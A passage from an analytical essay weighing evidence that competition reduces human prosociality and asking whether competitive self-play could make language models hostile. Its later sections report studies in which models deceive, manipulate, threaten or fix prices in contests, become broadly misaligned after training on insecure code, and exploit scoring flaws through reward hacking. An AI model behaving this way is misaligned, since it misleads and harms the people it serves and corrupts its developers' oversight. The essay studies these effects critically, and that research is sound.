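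Huber and colleagues tried to explain the variation by coding whether each design measured giving or cheating, whether the contest had a cash prize, and whether misbehaving helped people win. Together, these features explained only about 6% of the variation. To test an explanation properly, researchers need to change one feature and hold everything else constant, as Moyal and Ritov did when they changed "helping" to "dividing".

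The pooled harm was not statistically significant in the half of the designs that other research teams rated as better tests, although the ratings did not reliably predict a design's result. In four designs, dropout rates differed noticeably between people who were competing and people who were not. Excluding those designs lowers the average effect to 0.066 SD across the other 41. All the experiments took place online among strangers, and the organisers asked for designs that took no more than fifteen minutes, so they can't show whether effects last. Kosse and colleagues did find lower prosociality years after a long school competition.

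Most importantly, the average combines different kinds of bad behaviour. Twenty-three designs measured cheating or deception, nine measured donations to charity, nine measured generosity to other participants and four measured something else. Someone who keeps 50 pence instead of donating it counts as behaving less morally, but has not acted aggressively. The pooled figure is therefore good evidence of a small average decline in moral behaviour, but not of a greater willingness to hurt people.

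Grosch and colleagues cite experiments by Jauernig, Uhl and Luetge that gave people a chance to destroy others' money after a contest, and report that competition led to more of this behaviour, particularly among winners. Results vary a lot between designs, so this finding needs to hold up with different contests, prices and victims before it can support a general conclusion.

### Preschoolers after the game

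In the preschool study by Bay-Hinitz and colleagues, competitive games made children more aggressive and cooperative games made them less aggressive, both during the games and in free play afterwards. Observers also counted acts of cooperation. The two kinds of game differ in the way Deutsch described. In ordinary musical chairs, for example, a child stays in only by taking a seat that another child wants. In a cooperative version, nobody goes out, and everyone has to fit onto fewer and fewer chairs.

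The four classes changed games at different times, and the researchers reversed the order of conditions, so a quarrel in one class or a change in the weather is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The study counted both cooperative and aggressive behaviour. After competitive games, cooperation fell and aggression rose. The payment experiments mostly measured only how much people gave or claimed, so aggression would usually have to be inferred from a lack of generosity.

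However, the 70 children came from only four classes, and children in a class copy and provoke one another, so the study has far fewer than 70 independent observations. The adults running the games may also have behaved differently after the cooperative games. For example, a teacher who has just helped children share chairs may go on encouraging them to share toys.

The children also spent free play with the classmates they had just competed against. A child who shoved someone may have been retaliating against the boy who took his chair ten minutes earlier. Researchers could separate such grudges from a wider effect by mixing the classes after the games, so that each child spent free play with children he had not competed against.

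## Lasting change after months or years of competition

A preschooler who shoves a classmate after musical chairs may stop behaving aggressively within hours. Years of competing could have a more lasting effect if they changed what people do without thinking. The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues have proposed a way this might happen, the social heuristics hypothesis. They suggest that people learn rules of thumb for dealing with others from whatever usually benefits them in daily life, and then follow those rules by default even in situations where they don't help.

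For example, a shopkeeper in a small town learns that honesty keeps customers. On holiday, in a restaurant she will never visit again, she tells the waiter that he has undercharged her. She speaks up without stopping to work out that staying silent would do her no harm.

A habit of competing could form in the same way. A salesman whose bonus depends on outselling his colleagues loses money whenever he gives one of them a lead, so he stops, and in time he may become slower to help his neighbours too. But he has only learnt to withhold help, so the hypothesis predicts that he won't become aggressive unless hurting colleagues, perhaps by sabotaging their sales, has also earned him money.

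If the hypothesis is right, competition should also affect people most when it takes up a large share of their lives. A woman who plays chess on Thursdays and spends the rest of the week among people who return favours should keep her cooperative habits. This might be why teenagers who had played football for longer treated their classmates no worse. A contest for school grades takes up most of a pupil's day, so its effects should carry over more.

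Habituation would work against all this, because people respond less to something the longer it goes on. A pupil might resent being ranked in the first month and hardly think about it by the second year.

Even a well-established habit should fade once the contest ends and people learn new rules. Suppose each new encounter replaces a fixed share r of the old habit. Then

habit remaining after n encounters = original habit × (1 − r)ⁿ

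If people lose 1% of the habit in each encounter (r = 1%), half of it is gone after 69 encounters, which for most people means a few weeks. The effect can therefore last for years only if people unlearn the habit very slowly or their later surroundings keep rewarding it.

### Learning to cooperate in twenty minutes

In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Peysakhovich and Rand tried to create such habits in the laboratory with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the experiment, players earned 4 units each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the cooperator got nothing and the defector got 5 units in one version of the game and 6 in the other.

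After every round there was a fixed chance that the same pair would play again. If a partner cooperates until someone crosses him and defects from then on, the two versions reward opposite behaviour:

| | Long games | Short games |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another round | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Average number of rounds | 8 | 1.14 |
| Expected earnings from always cooperating | 4 × 8 = 32 | 4 × 1.14 ≈ 4.6 |
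| Expected earnings from always defecting | 5 + 7 = 12 | 6 + 0.14 ≈ 6.1 |

Ninety-six people played about fifty rounds of one version or the other, with a series of partners. Those in the long games soon cooperated most of the time, and those in the short games mostly defected. Because cooperation earns more, Peysakhovich and Rand gave the long-game players a smaller sum at the start. These players finished this stage with slightly less money than the others, so feeling richer can't explain any generosity that followed.

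Everyone then played several games, once each, with anonymous partners. In the dictator game, one person decides how to split 100 units with someone who has no say. In the trust game, one player can give 50 units to another, who receives three times as much and decides how much to return.

| Later choice | After long games | After short games |
|---|---|---|
| Share given in the dictator game | 22.7% | 9.5% |
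| Share returned in the trust game | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Share given in an online dictator game to someone who had played no earlier game | 27.4% | 16.5% |

The laboratory experiment had fewer independent observations than participants, because Peysakhovich and Rand assigned whole sessions to one version of the game, with only three sessions of each. Six sessions can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if participants in every long-game session had been more generous on average than those in every short-game session, a split that extreme, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in ten. The online experiment, with 237 people, is more reassuring. It also rules out grudges and gratitude as explanations, because the recipients had never played with anyone.

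Neither experiment had a group that skipped the first stage, so it is unclear whether the long games made people kinder or the short games made them meaner. Peysakhovich and Rand expected Americans to resemble the long-game players before they started, since cooperation usually benefits them in daily life. In a later experiment, 168 people at an American university played both versions in one session. They gave less in a dictator game afterwards than they had beforehand, whichever version came last. If people carried over what they had learned most recently, those who finished with long games should have given more. However, players cooperated only about 55% of the time even in the long games, perhaps too seldom to form a habit.

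The prisoner's dilemma also isn't a zero-sum contest, because both players do badly if they both defect. People in the short games learnt that helping didn't benefit them, whereas people competing for a single prize learn that somebody has to lose. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how habits spread to other situations than about competition.

### Habit or a sense of what is right?

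If the carry-over comes from habit, people who stop to think should show less of it. Peysakhovich and Rand gave participants three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One asked how long 50 printers would need to print 50 pages if 10 printers print 10 pages in 10 seconds. The answer is 10 seconds, but many people say 50. Among the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, those from the long games were more generous. Among the 31 who got all three right, the difference was not significant.

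This fits the hypothesis, but 31 people are too few to show that careful thinkers are immune. The puzzles also measure skill with numbers, and people with that skill may have noticed sooner that the rules had changed. Many other experiments found that people give more when they have to decide quickly or while distracted, but Peysakhovich and Rand acknowledge several that found no such effect.

A second experiment, with 122 people, tested whether the early games also changed how people punished others. After the same first stage, some participants watched two others play and could spend up to 20 units to reduce a player's earnings by five times as much. People from the long games punished the most selfish players more heavily than people from the short games, and targeted selfishness more precisely. Learning to cooperate therefore made people more willing to hurt selfish players, which is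 a form of aggression, even though it had made people more generous in the first experiment.

Participants could also punish members of their own group after everyone had contributed to a common pool. People from the long games almost never punished someone who had contributed at least as much as they had, but some people from the short games did. Paying 1 unit to take 5 from such a person makes sense only if the punisher puts a weight below −0.2 on that person's payoff or has some other motive, such as revenge. This punishment is the closest the experiments come to showing spite, but the difference between people from the long and short games could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). There was slightly better evidence that people from the short games punished others more when those others had contributed more (p = 0.098).

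Peysakhovich and Rand concluded that the early games had changed players' sense of how people should behave. Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand tested a different way of encouraging cooperation in *From good institutions to good norms* and reached a different conclusion. They had 516 Americans play ten rounds online in groups of three. In each round, players received 140 points and chose how many to put into a pool, which the experimenters enlarged and shared out equally. In some groups, an automatic inspector checked contributions at random and fined anyone who had held back any points.

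Participants contributed an average of 46% of their points without inspections and 83% with them. They then played a dictator game with someone new. Those who had faced inspections gave 32.4% of their money, compared with 25.3% for the others, a difference of about 0.27 SD. But those who had faced inspections didn't spend significantly more on punishing a selfish stranger. Stagnaro and colleagues take this as evidence for habit. The inspections had rewarded contributing but not punishing, so a habit should have increased only generosity, whereas a changed sense of right and wrong should have affected punishment too.

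That argument is reasonable, but the word "pays" is a problem because selfishness still earned players slightly more, even at the highest inspection rate, 20%. At that rate, each point a player held back saved her at least 0.5 points and lost her an average of 0.3 in fines. The players may have misjudged the risk, or they may have carried over what everyone around them had been doing, whether or not it earned them more.

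The difference in giving also varied with the order of the later games. When the dictator game came straight after the group game, people who had faced inspections gave 36.8% and the others gave 25.2%. When the punishment game came in between, they gave 28.1% and 25.5%. The contrast between the two orders could be due to chance. If it is real, much of the effect disappeared during one short task, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting habit.

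Other experiments suggest the effect wears off. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two in which players moved from games that rewarded cooperation to games that didn't. The players cooperated more than usual at first, but not for long. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, found that contributions to a common pool stayed above their usual level just after the incentives ended, and that the effect of rewards lasted longer than that of sanctions.

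Peysakhovich and Rand reply that real environments don't end after twenty minutes. Someone who works in a cutthroat office experiences competition every day, so even a short-lived effect could shape how she treats strangers for as long as she works there. This is plausible, but it implies that the effect will fade after she changes jobs. To find out whether competition has lasting effects, researchers have to follow people after they leave it.

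### A contest for university places

Kosse and colleagues did this with pupils in Chile. Few pupils from poor families there get into the selective universities, which admit people mainly on a national exam. In 2014 the government began PACE, a scheme that guarantees a university place to pupils at certain disadvantaged schools if their marks over the last four years of school put them in the top 15% of their year. They still have to sit the national exam, but the score doesn't affect their PACE place.

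When the government expanded the scheme in 2016, 221 more schools qualified, and it chose 64 of them at random. Kosse and colleagues studied those 64 and another 64 drawn at random from the rest. Pupils learnt of the scheme at the start of their second-to-last year, too late to change schools because of it. Two years of their marks were already fixed, so they had two years left to overtake one another.

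A typical year group had about 66 pupils, so around ten would win a guaranteed university place, and anyone who climbed into the top ten pushed someone else out. At the other schools, pupils competed with the whole country in the exam, and one classmate's good marks made almost no difference to another's chances. The trial therefore compares competition against classmates with competition against the whole country. The guarantee was valuable, because only about a third of the top 15% at the schools without it got into university.

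At the end of the two years, pupils filled in a questionnaire at their desks about helping others, trusting people and returning favours. Four years later, Kosse and colleagues sent an online survey to those they could still reach. It repeated the earlier questions and added others, including some about former classmates. The table shows the 2023 working paper's results for how much lower prosociality was among pupils from PACE schools. The conclusions are the same in the abstract of the version later published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*.

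| Measure | Pupils | Difference (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of school | 5,343 | −0.12 | −0.21 to −0.03 |
| Four years later, all questions | 1,018 | −0.15 | −0.27 to −0.02 |
| Four years later, towards people in general | 1,018 | −0.12 | −0.26 to +0.02 |
| Four years later, towards former schoolmates | 1,018 | −0.13 | −0.25 to −0.01 |

The third row matters most for carry-over because it concerns people who took no part in the contest. A grudge against old rivals would produce the effect in the last row but not the one in the third. Kosse and colleagues call the third-row result significant at the 10% level and conclude that competition changed a general trait. The estimate is as large as the one at the end of school, but this is the only row whose interval includes zero, so the result supports their conclusion only weakly.

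It is also unclear whether the effect stayed the same size. Kosse and colleagues asked the same 1,018 people the same three questions at both dates. The gap between the two kinds of school changed by only 0.003 SD, and they describe the effect as fairly stable. But the margin of error is about 0.14 SD either way, so on these questions the effect could have disappeared or doubled. The gap on the full set of questions four years later is better evidence that the effect lasted.

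The trial also can't show whether people partly get used to competition. The pupils hadn't got used to it completely, since there was still an effect after two years, but nobody surveyed them after three months, when the effect might have been larger. The effect at the end of school was 0.12 SD, close to the 0.09 SD that Huber and colleagues found in experiments lasting a few minutes. If competition built up a habit, two years of it should perhaps have had a much larger effect than a few minutes, though the two studies measured different things.

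### How far to trust the Chilean result

The 1,018 people who answered the last survey were only about 11% of the 9,006 pupils in the 128 schools. This would bias the result if, for example, helpful people from PACE schools were especially likely to have changed their email address. But response rates were similar in the two groups, and the pupils who replied had similar earlier test scores, sex and family poverty.

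Kosse and colleagues also calculated how much differences in who replied could have distorted the result. They removed either the most or the least prosocial answers from the group that replied more often, until the response rates matched. This put the effect between −0.23 and −0.03 SD four years later, and between −0.29 and −0.006 SD at the end of school. Both ranges are below zero, but they do not include sampling error, so under the least favourable assumptions neither effect would be distinguishable from zero.

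All the answers are self-reports. Researchers chose the original questions because the answers predict what people do with real money in experiments, but no pupil in this trial had to give anything up, and the question about donating part of an unexpected 128,000 pesos was hypothetical. After two years of watching classmates guard their notes, pupils may have become less helpful, or they may only have become more willing to admit that they put themselves first.

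No question was about aggression. The closest was in a government survey of the same schools, in which pupils reported whether they fought a lot during group work. Kosse and colleagues combined this with questions about support from classmates and about teachers encouraging everyone to take part, to measure how competitive a school felt. The combined score was 0.09 SD higher in PACE schools. It doesn't show whether the pupils fought more, and "fighting" during group work may only mean arguing.

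That survey is also a poor check on whether the scheme made schools more competitive, because a lack of support from classmates is close to what the trial set out to explain. Teachers' answers are a more independent measure. About 26% of teachers in ordinary schools agreed that pupils competed hard for the best grades, and the figure was about 11 percentage points higher in PACE schools. With only 165 teachers, the difference could be due to chance.

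Tincani, Kosse and Miglino (2026), in *Beliefs and the Incentive Effects of Preferential College Admissions*, found that pupils in the same PACE schools studied less and learnt less, by about 0.1 SD. Many pupils overestimated their rank, and those who thought they were safely inside the top 15% cut their effort most. These results don't seem to fit the "enduring competitive pressure" that the University of Würzburg's *Competition in the Classroom* (2025) describes in its account of the trial.

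However, pupils who work less may still care just as much about rank. A pupil who thinks she is just inside the top ten can protect her place without any effort by refusing to explain algebra to the boy in eleventh. The drop in learning probably explains little of the drop in prosociality. Pupils who scored one SD higher on an earlier test were 0.107 SD more prosocial, so a 0.1 SD loss in learning would account for only about 0.01 of the 0.12 SD.

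Random assignment shows that the scheme caused the fall in prosociality, but not which part of it was responsible. PACE schools also ran orientation classes for about two hours a month, and more of their pupils went on to university. Kosse and colleagues found no sign that teachers had changed how they graded or taught. When they looked only at pupils outside the top 15% at the start, whose chances of going to university had hardly changed, the gap again did not clearly change over the four years. Rivalry between classmates remains the most likely explanation.

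The University of Würzburg suggests reducing the harm by ranking poor pupils across a whole region, so that classmates compete with each other less, or by having schools compete as teams. Team competition might only shift the harm from classmates to pupils at rival schools. The Swiss officers whose platoons competed cooperated more among themselves, but also paid to hurt cooperative members of rival platoons.

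### Less kind or less trusting?

People can become less helpful without caring any less about others, if they come to expect worse of them. In Levine's model, someone whose own altruism is a = 0.3 puts that same weight on the payoff of strangers she thinks as kind as herself. If two years of rivalry convince her that they are merely selfish (b = 0), and λ is again 0.5, her weight becomes

w = (0.3 + 0.5 × 0) / 1.5 = 0.2

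She would once have paid 1 to give a stranger 4 (−1 + 1.2 = +0.2). Now she would decline (−1 + 0.8 = −0.2), although a hasn't changed.

The dictator game removes part of this problem, since the recipient makes no choice for the giver to predict. Players may still have doubted that the recipient deserved anything. Peysakhovich and Rand tested this with the trust game players who decided how much money to return. These players knew their partner had already trusted them with money, so they had less reason to think badly of him. The early games affected them about as much as they affected givers in the dictator game. Together with the online gifts to people who had played no earlier game, this suggests a change in preferences, though Peysakhovich and Rand acknowledge that they can't rule out beliefs entirely.

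Beliefs changed as well. People from the short games expected a partner to return 33 units on average, while people from the long games expected 48. The short-game group was also less likely to agree that most people can be trusted. The American Economic Association's *Beyond institutional enforcement* (2021) describes an experiment by Florian Engl, Arno Riedl and Roberto Weber in which participants played two group games at once, and a rule in one game forced everyone to contribute a minimum. Participants also contributed more in the game without the rule, partly because they wanted to cooperate more and partly because they expected others to. They didn't become more trusting in a later trust game.

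In Chile, prosociality fell on all three questions at the end of school. Belief that people have only the best intentions fell by 0.07 SD. Willingness to help for nothing in return fell by the same amount, and willingness to return a favour fell by 0.12 SD. Distrust doesn't easily explain the drop in returning favours, because the other person has already been kind. The drop suggests that preferences changed, unless the pupils had begun to suspect that people do favours to get something in return.

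The distinction affects how long the damage should last. Someone who has become too suspicious can learn from pleasant colleagues that most people are decent, and four years should be enough time to do so. But suspicious people give others fewer chances to prove them wrong. For example, a graduate who never lends a colleague money won't find out that the colleague would have repaid it.

### Fishermen and classrooms

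Long experience in a job may also affect how willing people are to compete. Leibbrandt, Gneezy and List (2013) compared fishermen in Brazil who work alone with those who work in crews. Local fishing conditions largely determine which way a man works, which reduces self-selection, though men who dislike the work can still leave it. In an experiment, the men who fished alone were more willing to compete, and this difference appeared only with experience on the job.

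This fits the idea that years of work shape people's habits. But fishing alone isn't a contest, and wanting to compete is different from wanting to hurt someone. A lone fisherman may choose to be paid by rank because he is used to relying on himself.

Van Ryzin and Roseth's trial of cooperative learning comes closer to measuring aggression, because it measured bullying. They randomly assigned 15 American middle schools to teach as usual or to use cooperative lessons, in which pupils need each other to succeed, as in Deutsch's positive links. The cooperative lessons reduced bullying, at least among pupils on the margins of school life.

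The comparison schools taught ordinary lessons, which mix some competition with a good deal of working alone, so the difference in bullying doesn't show that competitive lessons increase it by a similar amount. Cooperative lessons may reduce bullying because an isolated child gets to know a few classmates and has someone to stand up for him, which removing competition from the classroom wouldn't achieve by itself.

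## What the human findings can tell us about trained AI agents

Developers train some language models, the systems behind chatbots, through a form of competitive practice called self-play. One model plays both sides of a game, and training makes the winning side's moves more likely in future. If competitive practice makes people more aggressive outside the contest, and training a model to win resembles that practice in the relevant ways, then by analogy such training should make models more aggressive outside their games.

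The evidence that competitive practice makes people more aggressive is weak. The trial in Chilean schools found a small fall in prosociality, and no comparable trial has shown a lasting rise in aggression. But this shouldn't reassure us about AI models, because expecting them to change as little as people do also assumes that they are like people.

### Where people and models differ

| | People who compete for years | Models trained to win |
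|---|---|---|
| What earns a reward | Victory, but also friendship and fair play | Whatever the developer's scoring counts, often only victory |
| Share of life or training | A few hours a week in most sports, most of the day in a ranked school | All of the self-play stage, which follows much longer general training |
| Starting disposition | Varies between people | Varies between models |
| Bodily arousal | Fades after the contest | None |
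| Self-selection | Aggressive people may choose rough sports | The developer chooses |
| Knowledge that it is a game | Pitch, kit and whistle | The wording of the prompt |
| Correction outside the contest | Parents, teachers, friends and courts | Whatever other training the developer adds |

Some explanations for human aggression don't apply to a model. People can mistake leftover adrenaline for anger at the next person who annoys them, but a model has no adrenaline. The most likely reason American football players fight more is that their friends would think less of them for backing down, a pressure that a model doesn't face.

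Habit has a plausible counterpart in trained agents. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on single games for 200 rounds of updates. Each round used 128 plays, counting the two sides of a game separately, for a total of 25,600. A tennis player with five matches a week would need almost a century to play that many. Nothing during this stage rewarded the model for kindness, although a penalty discouraged it from straying far from its original behaviour.

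A habit learnt in self-play might also last longer in a model than a similar habit would in a person. People unlearn a habit when new surroundings stop rewarding it, but a released model usually keeps the same weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the developer trains it again.

Training a model on competitive games can change what it does elsewhere, but some habits of reasoning carry over much more than others. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, all scored as zero-sum. Late in training, the models worked through a problem case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of their solutions to mathematics problems. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the mathematics solutions.

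### What a reward for winning teaches

It might seem that zero-sum training must teach spite, since every gain for the model is a loss for its opponent. But in a two-player zero-sum game, the other player's payoff is always the negative of one's own, so the formula for the weight on others' payoff becomes

U = own payoff + w × (−own payoff) = (1 − w) × own payoff

For any weight below 1, the best move is the one that maximises the player's own payoff. A generous player with a weight of 0.3 and a spiteful one with a weight of −1 would therefore play perfect tic-tac-toe in the same way. The reward can't favour either, so whether training produces spite depends on how the model generalises from what it has learnt.

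Rank-based reward is more worrying in a game where both sides could gain. One of Murphy and colleagues' choices ranges from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other person to 85 for oneself and 15 for the other. If a developer rewards a model for its margin of victory, the second option earns more reward, because it gives a lead of 70 instead of 50. The training then directly rewards spite. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton described this danger in their work on spiteful AIs.

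Some current training comes close to this. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write new zero-sum games, including bargaining games in which the players value goods differently. Both players can often profit from a trade in these games, but the scoring still treats one side's win as the other's loss.

Developers can also reward cooperation in the same game, much as the Edinburgh experiment paid students in three different ways for identifying coins. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained models on a negotiation game with cooperative, competitive and intermediate rewards. With human partners, the trained models scored 2.5 to 6 times as high as the untrained models, in both cooperation and competition. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), models trained on the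 sum of both players' rewards cooperated, while those trained on their own rewards tried to exploit their partners. These experiments show that the reward shapes how models behave in the game, but not how either kind of model would treat someone who wasn't playing.

### Different models start from different places

The effect of training may depend on how cooperative a model was beforehand. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a single game. The models differed much less on an index of competitiveness, where they scored between 0.28 and 0.38.

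A model's successor may also behave quite differently. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% between OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Testing how one model responds to competitive training may therefore reveal little about how its successor would respond.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) reported instead that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played once. Game length explains some of the disagreement, because many of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. But game length can't explain all of the disagreement, because Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

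Ordinary training changes cooperation too. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Copies of the same model played 200 rounds of several social dilemmas. In most of these games, seeing more of the past rounds made the trained models cooperate less, and training had made this effect stronger. A study of competitive training therefore needs a comparison model that had just as much training on something else. Otherwise, researchers could mistake an effect of training in general for an effect of competition.

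### After-effects without adrenaline

Models have no arousal, but a game can still affect what they do next because its text remains in the conversation. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had four models play five-round social dilemmas in groups of three. Before and after each game, the models answered yes-or-no questions about traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism.

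When all three players had the same instructions, the share of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers endorsing the idea that the ends justify the means rose by 19 percentage points. Llama 3.3's psychopathy score rose by 17 points. Qwen 2.5's willingness to manipulate people fell by 14 points, and gpt-oss-120b hardly changed on the antisocial traits. Adding one player with instructions to win by any means made Llama much worse, raising its Machiavellianism score by 36 points.

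Like a tennis player's irritability after a match, these after-effects don't last. The games didn't change the models' weights, so a new conversation would start from the original model. Within the same conversation, though, the game's text remains, whereas a player's heart rate falls after the match.

It is unclear how far the competition caused the changes. Chang and colleagues compared the models before and after playing, but not with models that had held an equally long conversation about something else. The instructions also described every player as "a competitive game player". Repeating them before each turn, which should have kept the models steady, made three of the four score worse on most of the antisocial traits. The repeated label may have acted as a cue, like the words about rivalry in Buser and Dreber's sentences. Adding reminders of each model's own earlier views, such as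 the importance of kindness, removed most of this effect. Llama's psychopathy score rose by 46 points with repeated instructions alone, but by only 1 point with the reminders. These results are all self-reports, and none of the models had a chance to harm anyone after the game.

### Models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on contests and then measured harmful conduct. They used two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three tasks: advertising products, campaigning for political candidates and posting about news stories. In each contest, a model wrote two messages about the same subject, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the winning message. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of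 each message.

El and Zou tested the models on products, candidates and stories that weren't in the training data. Another language model checked the messages for misconduct, and the table gives the percentage it flagged. Where there are two figures after training, the first is for imitation alone and the second for the version with audience predictions.

| Misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
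|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.43, 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41, 2.60 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69 | 30.01, 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45, 24.97 |
| Election disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97, 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41, 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.69, 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24, 1.37 |
| Disinformation about news | 1.66 | 3.97, 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64, 5.53 |

Relative figures make some of these changes look large. Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose by 57%, but only from 0.91% to 1.43%. If Qwen wrote one advertisement for each of the 1,024 products tested, the number of misleading advertisements rose from about nine to about fifteen, a difference that chance could easily produce. El and Zou averaged three runs of the check, which reduces checking errors but not the chance variation in the advertisements themselves.

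The rise in Qwen's disinformation about news, from 1.66% to 4.79%, is too large to dismiss in this way. But Llama's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training, even though its posts became more popular. Training to win an audience therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful.

The link between winning and misconduct is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Qwen's advertisements had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation after a training method that improved its win rate by only 0.08 percentage points. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain came from Llama trained by imitation alone, and the rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama trained with audience predictions.

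A larger problem is that El and Zou didn't compare competition with another way of rewarding persuasion. A model trained on messages that an audience rated above a fixed standard might exaggerate just as much without any rival. The Ghanaian experiment with ballpoint pens separated the effect of competition from the effect of reward by paying some workers for reaching a target.

El and Zou measured misconduct only in the tasks on which they had trained the models, where exaggeration may help to win. They didn't test whether the misconduct carries over to other situations, such as whether the same model would mislead someone who asked for medical advice. Their results also don't show aggression, because a model can invent a selling point without aiming to harm the buyer.

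Models also behave badly in contests they weren't specially trained to win. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. The agents' instructions were to make a profit, and neither encouraged nor forbade deception. About 12.6% of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. An agent that had received such an email had 1.65 times the usual odds of replying in kind. This is evidence of misconduct and retaliation during a contest, but the study did not test the agents afterwards.

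### Narrow training can have broad effects

The effects in people are small, but the effects in models could be larger. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes that users hadn't asked for. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Nobody has found that learning one bad practice at work makes a person behave badly in every other part of life.

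This result shows that broad change is possible, but it doesn't show that competitive training will cause it. In every training example, the model betrayed a user who trusted it, whereas beating an opponent at poker betrays nobody. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the broad effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or when users in the training data said they wanted the insecure code for educational purposes.

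The educational version matters most here because the model learnt to write the same kind of code, but with a different meaning. Trulson's taekwondo classes applied a similar idea to people, though his evidence for it was poor.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has applied this idea to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring of a task instead of doing the task properly. Dubiński and colleagues describe work there by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on inoculation prompting, in which the model is told in its training prompts that reward hacking is allowed, so that it no longer looks like defiance of the developer's wishes. In their own experiments on other kinds of bad conduct, Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that such prompts can prevent misbehaviour on standard tests.

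A developer could try the same with contests, by stating during self-play that both sides have agreed to a game in which bluffing is fair. But a model that has learnt to keep a behaviour inside the game can still show it when something outside resembles the game. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

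The same pattern appeared with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on data that was 20% insecure code behaved well on standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked to answer in a format that resembled the code. Later training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation didn't remove the problem. Inoculation prompts had a similar weakness, because prompts with a similar form could trigger the misconduct, even some with the opposite meaning.

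By analogy, a model trained to win might behave well in ordinary conversation and badly in a salary negotiation. Distinguishing games from real situations protects people outside the game only if the model recognises when it isn't in one. A footballer knows the match is over when the whistle blows, but a language model has only text to go by, and a prompt about a real auction can look much like one about a game.

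### What researchers measured after zero-sum training

The most direct test would be to train a model on zero-sum games and then observe how it treats people who took no part in them. The leading studies of zero-sum self-play, *SPIRAL* and *GAMESMITH*, measured reasoning and success at unfamiliar games, and their main results include no test of willingness to help or harm. In *SPIRAL*, the average score of one model with 4 billion parameters on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. *GAMESMITH*, published in October 2026, started with 26 new games and three existing ones, and the same base model's average on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5% to 64.9%.

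Most of the improvement in *GAMESMITH* came before the model had competed. It first learnt from records of a larger model playing against itself, which raised the average to 62.5%. Self-play added the remaining 2.4 points. If a model trained this way became more hostile, researchers would have to check whether it had learnt the hostility by competing or by imitating the larger model.

Yuan and colleagues came closer to the question by testing how well models cooperate after training on contests. One test was *Hanabi*, a card game in which players can't see their own cards, give each other hints and share a single score. In another, copies of the model worked together on mathematics and science questions.

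| Games used in training | Score on a small version of *Hanabi* | Average score on questions answered together |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 50.5 | 80.2 |
| Poker | 45.0 | 81.5 |
| Tic-tac-toe and poker | 24.5 | 80.3 |
| *Hanabi* | 55.6 | 81.5 |
| All three | 54.3 | 82.2 |

The model trained on both contests did badly at *Hanabi*, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that models need cooperative games to learn cooperative skills. But the model trained only on tic-tac-toe scored almost as high as the one trained on *Hanabi* itself. If practising contests damaged cooperation, the models trained on a single contest should have done badly too. The combined model's poor score may have more to do with training on several games than with competition.

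On the questions the copies answered together, every model trained only on contests did slightly better than the untrained model, which scored 79.1. Adding *Hanabi* to the two contests raised the average by 1.8 points. Over half of that gain came from two more correct answers on a 30-question mathematics test.

These tests measure skill at cooperating, not willingness to do it. Both players in *Hanabi* receive the same score, so the formula for the weight on another's payoff becomes

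U = score + w × score = (1 + w) × score

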